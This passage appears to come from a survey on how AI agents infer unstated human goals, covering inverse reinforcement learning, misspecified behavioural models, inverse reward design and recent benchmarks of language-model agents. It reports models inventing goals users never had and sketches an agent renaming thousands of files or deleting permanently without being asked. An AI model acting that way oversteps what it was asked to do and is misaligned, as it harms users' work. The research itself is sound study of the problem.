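2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the three degenerate pairs with a few more lines. For the smoker who acts by rote, the program for the planner is "ignore the reward and follow the policy". The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
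3. Two minus signs turn any pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward function as its negative. The new pair produces the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple.

The last step affects sensible explanations too. Suppose she does in fact want to be healthy and is addicted. A program of nearly the same length describes a woman who wants the opposite of everything she wants, but acts as if her goals were reversed. An agent that relies on simplicity has no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

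Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify each of a person's biases and how strong it is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would contain a great many such details. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and a person can change their answer after hearing an argument.

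Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. The problem remains if the measure also counts computing time. It also remains if the measure counts only the planner or only the reward function, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Someone could design a programming language in which the right answer was the shortest, but they would have to know the answer first.

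People nevertheless work out each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they can't have got these *normative assumptions* from observation alone. One such assumption might be that a woman who throws away her cigarettes, buys more the next day and calls herself weak probably wants to quit. More observations of her smoking can't establish this assumption, because we use it to interpret them.

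The theorem is thus compatible with successful goal inference, but somebody has to supply the agent with assumptions. One such assumption is the Boltzmann model, which makes better actions more likely than worse ones and so excludes the woman who always does what she wants least. The theorem also covers only agents that see nothing but behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet by her opponent, Bob. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation. Someone who could follow the calculation in her head could tell them apart if they knew which part of it stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner, but working that out also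 requires assumptions.

If an agent makes the wrong assumption about how people choose, collecting more evidence can make it more confident of the wrong goal. Suppose smoking is worth 1 point more than abstaining to a woman who wants to smoke, and 1 point less to a woman who wants to quit. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 of smoking on a given evening. An agent that starts out 99% sure that a woman wants to quit will be 99.6% sure that she wants to smoke after seeing her do so ten evenings in a row. It will be wrong if she wants to quit but smokes because she is addicted.

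### How small errors in the behavioural model become large ones

No behavioural model describes a real person exactly, so an agent needs one that can tolerate some error. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved which errors the standard models tolerate when the agent has unlimited data. They used two tests of an inferred reward function, whether it has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

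A model that assumes people always act optimally fails both tests after any error. The Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. It also ranks all policies correctly if its only mistake is the value of β, because a wrong β just scales the inferred rewards up or down. So in the corridor example, where the agent had to guess β, a wrong guess affects how quickly the agent becomes confident, but with enough data it doesn't change which goal looks best. These guarantees don't cover the smoker, because she takes the worse action most often.

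None of the standard models for inferring goals from behaviour is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found no guarantee that a small error of this kind would lead to a reward function with similar best policies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. However small the error in the discount rate, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5.

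Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the team member's discount rate is 0.90 and the agent assumes 0.91. Any reward function that explains her behaviour under the agent's assumption can be shaped with a Φ of 10,000 when the drive is empty and 0 otherwise. The shaping would cancel out at a rate of 0.91, so to the agent the new reward function appears to fit just as well. At her real rate, the shaping adds 0.91 × 10,000 on reaching an empty drive, but only 0.90 × 10,000 cancels. The difference is a bonus of 100 for every day the drive is empty, ten times the reward for archiving a folder. If the error in the discount rate were smaller, a larger Φ would produce the same bonus. Looking up the right rate would not solve the problem, because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

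Similarly, the agent can misjudge what a person wants if it is wrong about what actions lead to. If it is slightly wrong about how many deletions are permanent, it will misjudge how much of the value of deleting comes from moving files to the recycle bin and how much comes from losing them permanently. Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead the agent. If the team member picks one of two plans 50.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of the time in the agent's sample, the agent infers the opposite preference. That may not matter if she hardly cares which plan she gets, but it will if she cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

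These theorems show that a very wrong reward function can fit a person's behaviour, but they don't show how often an agent would choose one. An agent that initially considers an enormous bonus for an empty drive unlikely would need a lot of evidence to adopt it. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions that the agent considers, which may rule out such cases, but the true one must still be among them. The results also matter less for an agent that only has to copy what someone does in a familiar setting, because it can do that well even if it is wrong about why she does it.

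### When the agent is wrong about the person's options

An agent can correctly model how a person chooses and still misjudge what she wants, because it is wrong about which options she was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging, but she doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes she saw both bags concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If it knew that she had seen only one bag, it would learn nothing from her choice.

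To measure the effect, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid containing lava. The person picked the best route from one list, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. Regret here is the value the robot lost compared with what it would have achieved had it known the person's real list:

| Routes on the robot's list | Where the best route was | Average regret |
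|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | On both lists | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and some others | On both lists | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and some others | On both lists | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and some others | Only on the robot's list | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's and some others | Only on the robot's list | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most errors made no difference to the robot's route. Some helped by making the robot more confident in the truth. The last row has a high average because a few cases had very high regret, up to 24.7. In one of these cases, a person has two bad routes and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. The robot's list leaves out her other route and contains shorter ones with less lava. Her choice is the worst on that list, so the robot infers that she wants to walk a long way and through as much lava as possible,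 which is the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, so that the list is less likely to omit those that would explain the person's choice. A long list isn't always safe, as the peanuts example shows, because it may include options she never considered. They also tested this with a simulated person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, and a robot that assumed she had considered and rejected the rest. Her route crossed lava that the other routes avoided, and the robot's regret was 0.666. The grids were small and artificial, and the lists were random except in this last test, so the averages don't predict how an agent would do on a real drive.

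### Better behavioural models

An agent with a wrong model could use a better one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, and later Chan, Critch and Dragan, added detail to the model by hand. Evans and colleagues let the agent infer a person's preferences along with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards. That would help with the smoker. Suppose temptation makes tonight's cigarette seem 2 points better than it is to a woman who wants to quit. She will then smoke with probability 0.73, the same as a woman who wants to smoke, so the agent's belief should stay at 99% however many cigarettes it counts. It can learn more from choices she makes when temptation is weaker, such as whether she buys cigarettes for next week. It still has to assume that those choices reflect her real goal better than her evening ones do.

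Others, including Shah and colleagues, have tried to learn the behavioural model from data. One method, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a promising first try, starts with a planner that is close to Boltzmann-rational and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. Another method trains the planner on tasks where the agent already knows the person's goal, then uses it where the goal is unknown. Each method needs an assumption that the data can't supply. The first assumes that people are nearly rational, and the second assumes that they make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks.

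### What language models assume about people

Normative assumptions might also come from language models. The text these models are trained on is full of people explaining, excusing and criticising each other's behaviour, so the models may have learned the assumptions people share without anyone having to write them down.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this on models from 2024. They asked the models to predict the choices people had made in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Larger models' predictions followed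 the rule more closely, with a correlation of 0.57 for Llama-3-8B and 0.80 for Llama-3-70B. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

They also gave the models 47 choices that people had made between sets of objects and asked what those people preferred. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers who saw the same choices. The two results fit together, because psychologists have found that people also interpret others as more rational than they are. GPT-4o seems to have learned how people interpret each other, which Armstrong and Mindermann said an agent would need, but it has also learned to overestimate how rational people are. An agent built on such a model might agree with every onlooker about what someone wants and be wrong for the same reason they are. This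 may be less of a problem with smoking than with biases that people rarely notice or write about, since there is plenty of text about addiction.

A study of somewhat newer models found a similar result using a game instead of gambles. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all choose 0. Real players usually stop after a step or two of reasoning, so a player who expects perfect reasoning will guess too low. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models overestimated their opponents' rationality and often lost by playing "too smart", whether their supposed opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet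 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick among the models tested. More capable models have appeared since, so neither study is strong evidence about current ones.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of several models in experiments that economists and psychologists designed to reveal human biases. The more advanced versions answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs. The experiments tested the models' own choices and judgements, not their predictions about people. A model could choose much as people do and still, like people, expect everyone else to be more rational.

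## Working out what an instruction leaves unsaid

A person who types an instruction chooses it over others she could have typed, so an agent can infer her goal from her words, much as it does from her actions. Her omissions are harder to interpret. People leave things out for different reasons, so the agent has to look for evidence in different places: the situation she had in mind when she wrote, her beliefs about what the agent will do, how she and her colleagues have maintained the drive, and what she says next.

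### What the writer had in mind

People usually write an instruction with a particular situation in view. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in a 2017 paper of that name, uses this situation as evidence. A designer writes a reward function for a robot while thinking about certain places where it will work. The robot then treats her reward function as a clue to what she wants, and asks which goals would have led her to write it for those places:

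P(r | w, M) ∝ P(r) × P(w | r, M)

P(w | r, M) ∝ exp(β V<sub>r</sub>(w, M))

Here r is the reward function that represents her real goal, w is the one she wrote, and M is the environment she had in mind. V<sub>r</sub>(w, M) is the average real reward a robot would collect in M if it optimised w. The second line is the Boltzmann rule again, with written reward functions as the options. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function that works well in the environment she imagined, but nothing about how well it works elsewhere.

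In the paper's example, a robot crosses open ground to reach a target. The designer has thought about grass and dirt paths but not about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. Some invented numbers show what the robot can learn. The test ground has two routes, ten squares of dirt or four squares of grass. Each dirt square costs 1 point. The robot doesn't know whether the designer wants to protect the grass, in which case each grass square costs 3 points, or doesn't mind, in which case it costs 1. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that she would mind lava very much, at 97 points a square, and otherwise lava costs the same as dirt. She could write "keep to the dirt" or "take the shortest route", and she writes the first. With β = 1, the calculation is:

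| What she wants | Probability before | Chance of writing "keep to the dirt" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the grass, lava is fine | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Protect the grass, avoid lava | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Grass is fine, lava is fine | 0.45 | 0.002 | under 0.01 |
| Grass is fine, avoid lava | 0.05 | 0.002 | under 0.01 |

Her instruction almost settles the question about grass but leaves the probability for lava at 10%, because a designer who dreads lava and one who doesn't care about it would have written the same instruction for a place without any. A robot that took her reward function literally would conclude that she doesn't mind lava, because she gave it no penalty.

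The robot still has to decide what to do when it meets lava. On a new site, the dirt route loses 10 points. A shortcut with three squares of dirt and one of lava loses 4 points if the designer doesn't mind lava and 100 if she does. If the robot starts with a 10% chance that she minds, the shortcut loses 13.6 points on average, so the robot stays on the dirt. If it starts with a 5% chance, the average loss is 8.8 and it crosses the lava. The decision therefore depends on a probability that somebody assumed before the robot read the instruction. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues made the robot cautious by having it judge each route by how badly it could turn out under the reward functions that were still plausible. But this caution would also keep the robot off a safe footbridge if the designer had never thought about bridges, and it doesn't help a robot whose camera mistakes lava for reddish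 dirt.

The same reasoning applies to standing instructions about the shared drive. Two years ago, when the drive held only documents, the team member told the agent to delete anything that nobody had opened for a year. Since then the editor has added raw footage, which can sit untouched for a year and a half before a cinema cut. The rule worked well on the old drive whatever she thought about footage, so it isn't evidence that she wants the footage deleted. The agent can work this out from the date of the instruction and a record of what the drive held then.

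### What the person wrongly takes for granted

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer understood the environment she was thinking of. The person in Mechergui and Sreedharan's tea example doesn't, because she believes that the robot can climb a ladder. To find out what she wants besides tea, the robot simulates the plan she gave it in the world as she believes it to be. The state she expects at the end puts limits on her full goal:

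stated goal ⊆ full goal ⊆ everything she expects to be true at the end

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". If the robot can bring about everything she expects, by whatever route, it will satisfy her full goal without knowing what it is. When it can't, it needs to find out which of her expectations matter to her, and the effort in her plan gives a hint. Say her plan has eight steps, although making tea with the nearest leaves takes only four. Something has to explain the other four. The robot adds each expected fact f to the stated goal in turn, and compares the shortest plan for the enlarged goal with the plan she gave:

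p(f) ∝ exp(−β |length of her plan − length of the shortest plan that includes f|)

If the shortest plan for tea with good leaves also has eight steps, good leaves explain her plan perfectly and get a weight of 1. Using a ladder explains it about as well, so the formula can't separate the two, and the robot has to ask her whether the ladder matters to her. If she says no, it looks for another way to get the good leaves. She would certainly object to tea without water, but the formula gives water a weight of only 0.02 (with β = 1) because the four-step plan already includes it. This does little harm, since the weights only affect the order of the questions. The robot drops a fact without asking about it only after finding that no plan can satisfy her.

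Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this method on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the algorithm found a plan that covered everything the simulated user expected without asking any questions. In the other 12, it asked about 28% to 95% of the facts in doubt. One problem took 29 questions on average, and few people would answer that many about one errand. The method also needs a complete plan from the user and a complete description of her beliefs, and a user who types "free up space" has supplied neither.

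Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, dropped both requirements. Their agent gets only the stated goal and a set of models of the world that the user might hold. It looks for *bottleneck states*, which every route to the goal passes through. A person has no reason to ask for something she thinks is bound to happen anyway, so if a state is a bottleneck in her model but not in reality, she may want it without having said so.

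Their example is a tourist who asks for a plan to get to the art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, and expects to walk across the river and through the city centre. The agent's fastest route goes underground and misses both. With some details added, the method works like this:

1. The agent lists the maps the tourist might have in her head. None of them includes the metro. In one, the old bridge is the only way across the river, and in another there is a second bridge further along.
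2. On each map, it looks for places that she couldn't avoid. To test the city centre, it imagines a large penalty for going there and a small reward for reaching the museum. If the best route still comes out ahead, there is a way round, and the centre isn't a bottleneck. The old bridge is a bottleneck on the first map and the city centre on both, so both places become candidate goals.
3. It checks which of the candidates it can fit into one real trip. If it can fit in all of them, it plans that trip and asks nothing.
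4. If it can't, it asks, starting with places that it can't reach at all. Say the old bridge is closed for repairs. If the tourist tells the agent that she wants to cross it, no plan will satisfy her, and the agent can stop there. If she doesn't care about the bridge, the agent plans a trip through the city centre.

Asking about the closed bridge first keeps the number of questions down. The agent can't guarantee any plan until it knows whether the tourist wants the bridge, so it would have to ask about it eventually, but it may never need to ask about the city centre. Tulli and colleagues prove that this order is optimal, and that the agent needs to check only a finite number of maps even if the tourist could have infinitely many beliefs about the city. Whether a place is unavoidable depends on which moves are possible, not on how likely each one is to succeed.

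In simulations on small grids, the method asked fewer questions than an agent that asked about every candidate. On six-by-six mazes it asked 3.8 questions on average instead of 6.8. On eight-by-eight grids it asked 3.2 instead of 11.6 in three of the four kinds of environment, but it saved no questions in the fourth, where doorways connect four rooms. Part of the computation for the larger grids took more than five minutes. No real users took part, so the results don't show whether people leave out bottlenecks that they care about.

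The method fits the team member's mistake about deletion well. If she believes that every deleted file spends thirty days in a recycle bin, the bin is a bottleneck in her picture of the drive. She would never write "and make sure I can get things back", because she knows of no other way to delete a file. An agent whose delete command is permanent can identify keeping files recoverable as a candidate goal without any evidence from her past behaviour.

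However, the agent will sometimes go to a lot of trouble over things that nobody wanted. People don't care about most of the things they consider unavoidable. The tourist may not care about the bridge, but if it is open, the agent will send her on a long walk across it without asking whether she would rather take a ten-minute train. Tulli and colleagues set the penalty for asking a question so high that avoiding one always outweighs shortening the trip. Their agent also considers only places that the tourist thinks she must pass through, so it would miss her wish to arrive before the museum closes.

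### What people have kept intact

Sometimes the agent can find evidence about an unstated goal before anybody speaks to it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah and colleagues, treats the present state of a room as the result of what people have been doing there. For each possible reward function, the robot works out how people with those preferences would have acted in the past, and how likely they would have been to leave the room as it is now:

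P(s | r) = sum of P(τ | r) over all past courses of action τ that end in state s

Suppose people have crossed the room 20 times since somebody put the vase in the middle of it. At each crossing, a person who didn't care about the vase would have a 20% chance of knocking it over, and a careful person would have a 1% chance. The probability that the vase is still standing is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.01, if people don't care, and 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.82, if they do. A robot that began with even odds and finds the vase intact should be 99% sure that they care. If people had crossed the room only once, it should be only 55% sure. The robot therefore needs to know how long people have been active in the room and what would have happened if they had been careless.

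The robot then adds what it has inferred to its assigned goal. If it is told only to get to the far side, it will walk round the vase. The same method can also find things that people want done. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated worlds, apples have piled up in a basket, and the robot infers that somebody has been picking them and would like more. In another, a vase stands where nobody could have reached it. The vase would be intact whatever people wanted, so the robot learns nothing about whether they care about it and may break it.

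On the shared drive, the strength of this evidence depends on how much effort people put into keeping what the agent finds. If somebody has renewed a folder's backup every week for three years, that is good evidence that they want the folder. Duplicate downloads may have lasted just as long only because nobody took the time to delete them. An agent that ignores the effort needed to delete files will wrongly conclude that the team wants the duplicates. And since five people use the drive, the backups may reflect the wishes of someone other than the woman who typed the request.

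### Goals that take shape during a conversation

All of these methods look for a goal that already exists. But the shopper who settled on a dairy-free vanilla cake didn't have that goal when she started. Ma and colleagues allow for this in their *open-universe assistance game*, which replaces the standard game's single fixed parameter θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. Nobody lists the possible goals in advance. The reward at any time is the number of current goals that the agent has satisfied.

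No known method can calculate exact probabilities over everything a person could say she wants, so Ma and colleagues built an approximation, GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), in which a language model does each step:

- *Proposing.* After each round of conversation, the model revises its candidate sets of goals and adds new ones. It may include goals that the person has only hinted at. For the cake, one set might be "vanilla, serves twelve" and another "vanilla, serves twelve, no dairy".
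- *Pruning.* The model removes sets that no longer fit the conversation and goals that the agent has already achieved, such as an item that is now in the basket.
- *Ranking.* The model compares the remaining sets two at a time and decides which is more likely given what the person has said. The winner gets two points for a win and the loser two points for a loss. If both seem likely, each gets one point for a win, and if both seem unlikely, each gets one for a loss.

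The agent then uses the share of a set's points that come from wins to estimate how plausible the set is. If "no dairy" beats both "vanilla" and "chocolate", and "vanilla" beats "chocolate", their shares are 1, 0.5 and 0. The agent acts on sets with a high share and consistent enough results, and it can use the conversation to find out more about the others. In a simpler version, the model just picks the most likely set. The shares measure how each set did against the others on the list, not the probability that a person has the goal in question. A wrong set can win every comparison if the other sets are also wrong.

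In one experiment, Ma and colleagues took 30 multiple-choice questions and treated the right answer as a goal that the model had to find. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, the pairwise method ranked it first every time, while models that simply picked the likeliest candidate or gave probabilities directly were right 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, the pairwise method's accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as the 33% and 37% for models that worked without any list of goals. Careful ranking therefore helped a great deal when the right goal was on the list, but hardly at all when it might not be, which is always the situation for an agent in a real conversation.

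Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD in longer conversations about grocery shopping, household chores in a simulated home and writing code, with language models playing the users. In each area, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, and cost slightly more per round. This result is modest because it relies on the best of several versions of GOOD. The gains were larger for coding and household chores than for groceries, where many different baskets would satisfy the same shopper. Language models also scored the results. In a small check on two of the areas, human scores for the agents' actions or baskets correlated with the model's at 0.99 and 0.85.

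GOOD's clearest advantage is that people can read its list of goals. If the shopper said only that her sister can't eat cream, but sees "no dairy" on the list, she can correct the agent before it buys anything. Ma and colleagues found that GOOD scored much higher than the other agents on whether an observer could trace its actions to a goal, but they expected this because the other agents had no visible list.

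### Language models on simulated phone tasks

Most agents that people use today have none of this machinery. A language model reads the request, gathers information with whatever tools it has, and acts. The models in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's phone tasks worked this way, and the best one met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. The 205 scenarios tested four kinds of unstated requirement: doing what the context implies, avoiding harm that can't be undone, protecting privacy, and accommodating a user's disability or other needs.

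In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague and asks the agent to connect the colleague's earphones so that they can take one each. Connecting them would satisfy the literal request, but the phone is playing in stereo, so each listener would hear only one channel, and the balance is set most of the way to the right. Switching to mono fixes the first problem but pauses the podcast. GPT-5 met all the requirements. It listed the devices, paired and connected the right one, checked the audio settings, switched to mono, centred the balance and pressed play. The user had mentioned none of these settings, but GPT-5 could find them all on the phone.

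The models often didn't look for the information that the instruction left out. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter studied 156 attempts that met some requirements and missed others, although the agent could have discovered what it needed. Some agents acted without checking the calendar or the current settings. Others turned on the main feature but missed a second setting that it depended on, or changed something permanently when the user needed the change for only an hour. The agents failed to gather evidence more than they failed to reason about it. Letting the models think for longer raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points.

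Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built the scenarios to be hard, so the 48.3% does not measure success on ordinary requests. One model wrote a scenario and another attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model added a complication, such as a deadline or a side effect, and the second tried again. The final set included only scenarios in which at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one met every requirement. Two independent experts also checked that users would share the requirements and that an agent could discover them.

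Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 met every requirement in 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 in 20.5% and GPT-5.2 in 33.7%. The difference between GPT-5 and the top model, GPT-5.2-pro, is within the margin of error, but the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is not. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at avoiding irreversible harm, with 50.0%, while GPT-5.2-pro scored highest at privacy, with 47.8%. The best model that anyone can download scored 27.3% overall. The agents couldn't ask the user anything, so a model got no credit if it would have handled a doubtful case by asking a sensible question.

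### Goals that the models invented

An agent can also go wrong by adding goals the person never had. A list of requirements is a poor test for this. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's lists include some things the agent must not do, but an agent that also changed five other settings would lose no points if the list didn't mention them.

Sikes and Sreedharan counted such additions. They took 500 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or planning observations for satellites, and removed one to five facts from each goal. They also gave the simulated user a few false beliefs about the starting situation. The model had to name the full goal after seeing the remaining facts, the real situation, the user's mistaken version of it and the plan the user expected. The language models had to do this without Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm, which was designed for this kind of evidence.

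Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model tested, found the complete set of hidden facts, with nothing extra, in 56% of the problems about planetary rovers but in only 15% of those about satellites. None of the models asked a question unprompted. That is less striking than it sounds, since the prompt had told them to name the goals. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first, and another language model, which knew the true goal, played the user and answered. The table compares the results before and after these questions, as percentages of the problems that each model completed:

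| Type of problem | Qwen: found all hidden facts | Qwen: invented goals | Gemma: found all hidden facts | Gemma: invented goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 27 → 35 | 25 → 38 | 18 → 55 | 19 → 38 |
| Serving snacks | 25 → 22 | 12 → 51 | 24 → 32 | 19 → 39 |
| Deliveries | 45 → 45 | 7 → 41 | 32 → 42 | 7 → 23 |
| Planetary rovers | 56 → 52 | 5 → 34 | 29 → 39 | 22 → 44 |
| Satellites | 15 → 16 | 5 → 19 | 8 → 9 | 17 → 21 |

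After asking the simulated user questions, Gemma-4-26B found more of the hidden goals and Qwen hardly improved. Both invented goals more often on every type of problem, even though the user often just listed the true goals. The simulated user also made mistakes. It sometimes said the goals in the problem file were complete when they weren't, or explained why some action would be useful, which a model could easily mistake for a wish. A real user could mislead an agent in much the same way. If the team member remarks that consistent file names would make old projects easier to find, she may only be thinking aloud. An agent that takes this as a goal might rename four thousand files and break the links in the editor's unfinished film.

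Inferring a goal the person doesn't have does more harm in some methods than in others. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm may bring about more than the person wanted, but only things she already expected to be true, so the result shouldn't surprise her. A language model isn't limited to adding things she expected.

### Requests that rest on a mistake

The models in these two studies are no longer the strongest available. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some models from mid-2026 on requests that wouldn't achieve the user's goal even if the agent carried them out perfectly. In its opening example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing module and asks the agent to install the package again. He has already installed it, but his program is running in a different Python environment, which can't find it, so reinstalling it won't help. He wants the program to run,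 and to achieve that the agent has to work out what he believes and why he is wrong.

To see how common such requests are, Ruan and colleagues examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In most of the others, they either followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. Asking may sometimes have been the right response, so the cases where the agents didn't adapt were not necessarily all failures. The 47% also covers every kind of gap, including details the programmer left out.

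The benchmark itself has 390 cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences. Models attempted each case in two ways. In one, the prompt just asked them to help. In the other, it told them to work out the user's beliefs and background first and use these in the solution. The second way was also tried with ten turns of earlier conversation. The table gives the average score for the solutions, out of 100, over the four subjects:

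| Model | Asked to help | Told to infer beliefs first | The same, with ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

Another language model scored the solutions against checklists, so the numbers are not percentages of users whose problem an agent solved. (The scorer was Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the models under test. Its scores agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 300.)

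All four models wrote better solutions when the prompt told them to consider what the user believed. They evidently had some ability to infer those beliefs but didn't use it fully when simply asked for help. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra reasoning alone. When Ruan and colleagues told GPT-5.6-Sol to think step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, it scored 26.0, barely more than when it was just asked to help. Telling an agent on the shared drive to consider what the team member thinks "delete" does could be an easy improvement.

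The much larger gain from earlier conversation is harder to interpret. Ten more turns reveal what the user believes, but they also contain facts about the problem. Ruan and colleagues didn't test models that saw the earlier turns and were simply asked to help, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from understanding the user. Some of the low scores without the earlier turns may also reflect missing information rather than poor inference. An error message alone often fits several causes, and the programmer's request is consistent with most of them.

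In a further experiment, Ruan and colleagues gave the models a description of the user's beliefs and background instead of asking them to infer it. Correct descriptions generally improved the solutions. With descriptions taken from other, randomly chosen users, every model scored lower on average than it did with no description. An agent that misreads a person's beliefs can therefore do worse than one that doesn't consider them.

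## When people's words and their choices point to different goals

An agent can learn about a person's goals from what she says and from what she chooses. Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences* and preferences that people report *stated preferences*. The two sometimes differ. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and may end up with an extremely long layover. If she had always paid a little more to avoid long layovers, her past bookings would have been a better guide than her request. Suppose instead that a man asks the agent that orders his groceries to help him stop eating crisps at night, and then buys a bag most evenings. His purchases suggest that he wants crisps, but an agent that concluded this would be ignoring his request for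 help to stop eating them.

The traveller's request was incomplete, while the man may be doing something he would rather not do. Whether an agent should trust the words or the choices depends on why they differ, and the agent usually has to infer the reason too.

### Choices compared with written instructions

Ellis and Huang tested both kinds of evidence on the same people. Participants in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. They then made 13 new choices. For each person, one Claude Opus 4.5 agent received the 13 earlier choices and another received only the instructions, and both predicted the new choices. Participants had a reason to write useful instructions because their bonus could depend on either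 agent's picks.

The analysis covers 267 people. It leaves out six whose instructions were useless (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who pasted in text they might not have written.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote after seeing her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

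An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time. Reading her instructions raised that by six percentage points, to 71%, and seeing her choices raised it by nine, to 74%. Two choices from the harder problems were enough to match the instructions, but two choices from problems where one lottery was clearly better raised the score only to 68%.

Most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so a text can hold most of the useful information. Its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often. When Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, most results were similar, but the instructions it wrote did no better than people's own. GPT-5.4 predicted 74% of the choices when it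 read Claude's instructions instead.

The averages hide large differences between people. The agent that saw choices did better for 46% of them, the agent that read instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The first agent's advantage was largest for people who departed from *expected utility theory*, the standard economic account in which people weight the value of each prize by its probability. With invented prizes, such a person might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so switching violates the theory.

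Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such reversals per person. The two agents did about equally well for people with none. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for the agent that read instructions and 2.6 points for the one that saw choices. A possible explanation is that people with reversals have preferences with more parts, which they have to name when they write an instruction but combine without naming when they choose.

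Participants also decided which of the two agents should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. An agent therefore can't reliably learn whether to go by someone's words or her choices by asking her. Which evidence an agent follows may also depend on the model. When the two kinds of evidence conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

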